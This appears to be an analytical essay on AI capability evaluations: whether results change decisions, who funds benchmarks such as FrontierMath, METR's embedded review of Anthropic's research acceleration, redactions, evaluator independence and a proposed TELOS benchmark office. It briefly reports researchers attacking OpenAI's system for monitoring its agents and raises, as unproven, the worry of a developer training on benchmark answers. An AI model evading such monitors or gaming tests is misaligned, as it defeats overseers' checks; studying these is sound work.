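Capability data changed a decision only if someone acted differently because of it, and quoting a result doesn't show that. The clearest cases of such a change involve specific faults.

In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. In 2026 two researchers from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that OpenAI says it has repaired the weaknesses that affected its working systems, though METR has not verified this. IBM's response to Gender Shades is a similar case.

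Governments have also used tests of whether AI could do a particular job to help decide how to spend money. The Food and Drug Administration ran its contest before buying anything. The loss of funding for machine translation after the ALPAC report was the oldest of these effects and probably the largest.

CAISI's study of DeepSeek is a weaker case because it supported a position several governments already held. They had banned DeepSeek from official devices months before the study appeared. METR says its president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony in September 2026 on incidents involving AI agents. Testimony gives lawmakers evidence, but they still have to act on it.

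In one recent case, it is unclear whether an evaluation influenced a company's decision. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI research. On 5 November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. The timing suggests that METR's work influenced the decision, but Anthropic said it based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

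The owner of a system can repair a security flaw, and a buyer can decline a product that fails a test, but nobody in particular has the job of responding to a rising trend. This may be why the METR chart has been so prominent in policy arguments even though it is hard to find a policy based on it.

### Who pays for the tests?

Good tests are expensive mainly because people have to write and check them. IFP reports that TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of simulated office work, took 3,000 person-hours, which it values at nearly $1 million. That is about $330 an hour, so the estimate is probably high. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, had a thousand contributors and a prize fund of $500,000.

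METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. The Star reports that its money comes mainly from philanthropies and that AI companies give it free computing credits but no cash. Taking no cash from the companies removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR's work would be harder if they stopped providing credits, and its donors may also have strong opinions about AI.

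FrontierMath shows what can go wrong when an AI developer funds a benchmark. Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024, when no model scored above 2%. In December OpenAI announced that its unreleased o3 model had scored about 25%. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's funding only after that announcement. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who had written problems didn't know about its role.

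Epoch said that its contract had prevented earlier disclosure, and admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. It also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch would keep the solutions to 50 of them private. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. This does not prove that OpenAI had cheated, because the released model differed from the announced one, OpenAI had used more computing power, and the two tests used different sets of problems.

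No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained on the answers. The harm was that readers in December had no reason to ask whether it had. They saw an impressive score on what looked like an independent test, and did not know that the company reporting the score had paid for the test and held most of its answers. Epoch would have lost very little by disclosing this on the first day, and readers could then have waited for a result on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had not seen.

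### METR inside Anthropic

Outside evaluators need access to a company's internal information, even when they are well funded. Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access in 2026 for the November assessment of how fast the company's models were improving. Bot Mutiny reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. They conducted about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

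The access mattered because much of the acceleration was invisible from outside. Mowshowitz points out that the released models alone could be consistent with steady progress and a single jump. Scores from unreleased models make continuing acceleration more plausible, and they raised the estimated rate from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the earlier rate. METR did not test the unreleased models itself. It worked from the company's records and interviews, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

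The estimate of 1.9 from published benchmarks is very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration, so METR's conclusion depends heavily on its other evidence.

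Readers can't see most of that evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had been removed and whether METR's findings depended on it. Bot Mutiny lists the withheld material as important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said publishing it could help other developers go faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

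Anthropic's reason is plausible. A detailed account of what speeds up AI research would be valuable to a competitor, and many readers of the assessment fear a faster race. But Anthropic could also withhold evidence because it is merely embarrassing, and outsiders can't tell which reason applies.

An earlier episode shows why access to the private version can matter. In August, Brinsa reports, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company put its central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was accurate, but few readers would have guessed from it that the estimate was so close to 2.

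#### Is METR independent enough?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, responds that METR has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. By contrast, bank supervisors have legal powers, and auditors must follow strict rules about personal connections.

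Gyges was right about authority. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed this person's work.

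METR's record on independence is better than Gyges's essay suggests. In May 2026, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised a staff survey for its small sample and framing. In November, it publicly disagreed with the company about the threshold. These actions suggest that METR doesn't tailor its findings to keep its access, but it still can't make Anthropic answer a question.

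The November report also shows why an outside reading of company data is useful. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Publishing only the staff figure would have given a very different impression from METR's twofold estimate.

#### Secrets and security

Wider access also creates a security risk, because each outside organisation that holds a company's research plans is another place attackers could steal them from. In 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and, in a second incident, had probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

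Steinhardt hopes that technology can reduce this problem. Auditors could analyse a model inside a secure computing system without being able to copy it, or a company could use cryptography to prove a fact about its training without revealing the details. Such tools would help evaluators who lack access, but they would have helped readers of the November report less, because METR had already seen the secrets and the difficulty was publishing them.

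A more direct remedy is to let a public body with a duty of confidentiality read the full version. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for this purpose. The public would still have to trust someone, but would no longer depend on one non-profit and the company that invited it.

### Company, non-profit or government?

Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise and independence, among other things, and should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's arrangement may fall short of operational independence, since EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplied METR's team with equipment and workspace. EconoTimes also cites Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI platform Hugging Face, who considers repeatable tests important alongside access.

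| | Company | Non-profit | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Complete, including unreleased models | Whatever the developer grants, and can withdraw | Mostly by agreement, though the EU can demand it for models on its market |
| Independence | Lowest, because the tester's employer sells the model | No product to sell, but often relies on developers for access and computing | No product to sell, but open to political pressure |
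| Skill | High, with the best knowledge of the model | High, with few staff | Strong in some bodies, but public salaries make recruitment harder |
| Speed | Can test throughout training | Often a week or more per model | Quick with early access, slow when it needs legal powers |

The categories overlap. METR works with the UK institute and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. Anthropic also uses SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consulting company Accenture.

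Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments did not measure AI, private companies would fund bodies that served their own commercial interests. FrontierMath partly fits that prediction, but METR doesn't, because philanthropy paid for it, a possibility their proposal overlooked. They also preferred to keep the core of the work inside government, partly so that officials would learn to understand the technology. That argument is stronger now, because a civil servant who has never run a test will struggle to judge a report whose most important pages are missing.

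Companies will go on doing most of the testing, since only they can test a model every week as they train it. Non-profits have invented better measures than most governments have, and can publish unwelcome results about both companies and governments. Governments can add a legal right to see the evidence and repeat a sample of the tests. Of the governments discussed here, only the EU clearly has such a right. Its powers apply to models that a company puts on the European market, so it is unclear how far they extend to a model that an American laboratory uses only internally.

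### Publicly funded challenges

Even with access, someone would still have to decide what to measure. Séb Krier and Zhengdong Wang argue in the IFP essay that companies favour tests of skills they can sell, academics favour specialised tasks they can publish, and important public problems with no obvious customer get less attention. They want the US government to pay for benchmarks and contests on those problems through a new office called TELOS.

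The pilot would last a year, with about ten programme managers inside an existing agency such as NIST. They would spend the first three months choosing five priorities with other agencies and outside experts. Outside groups would build and maintain the tests, and the office would endorse them and publish a leaderboard. Each evaluation would receive $5 million and the office $25 million. The total of $50 million is about a fifth of the prize money that federal agencies offered in the 2010s, and less than METR raised in six months.

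The essay's main example is drug development, where nearly 90% of promising drugs fail. No company has a reason to assemble a shared set of trial data. TELOS would pay for one, then challenge AI developers to predict from early data which drugs would succeed in the final, largest stage of trials.

Predicting trial results is a good choice of problem because the results matter and eventually become known. But many past results are public, so a model could reproduce them from its training data. The test would therefore have to use trials that are still running, which can take years to finish. A one-year pilot could collect predictions but would have few results to score them against.

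Krier and Wang would judge the pilot by whether it commissions five evaluations, whether leading AI companies use them, and whether scores begin to rise. The pilot could meet all three criteria without any patient getting a drug sooner. They give no estimate to support their claim that the programme could bring breakthroughs forward by decades. A better measure for the drug challenge would be whether companies or regulators changed any trial because of a prediction. The office could seal the first predictions during its pilot year and publish the scores as each trial's results come out.
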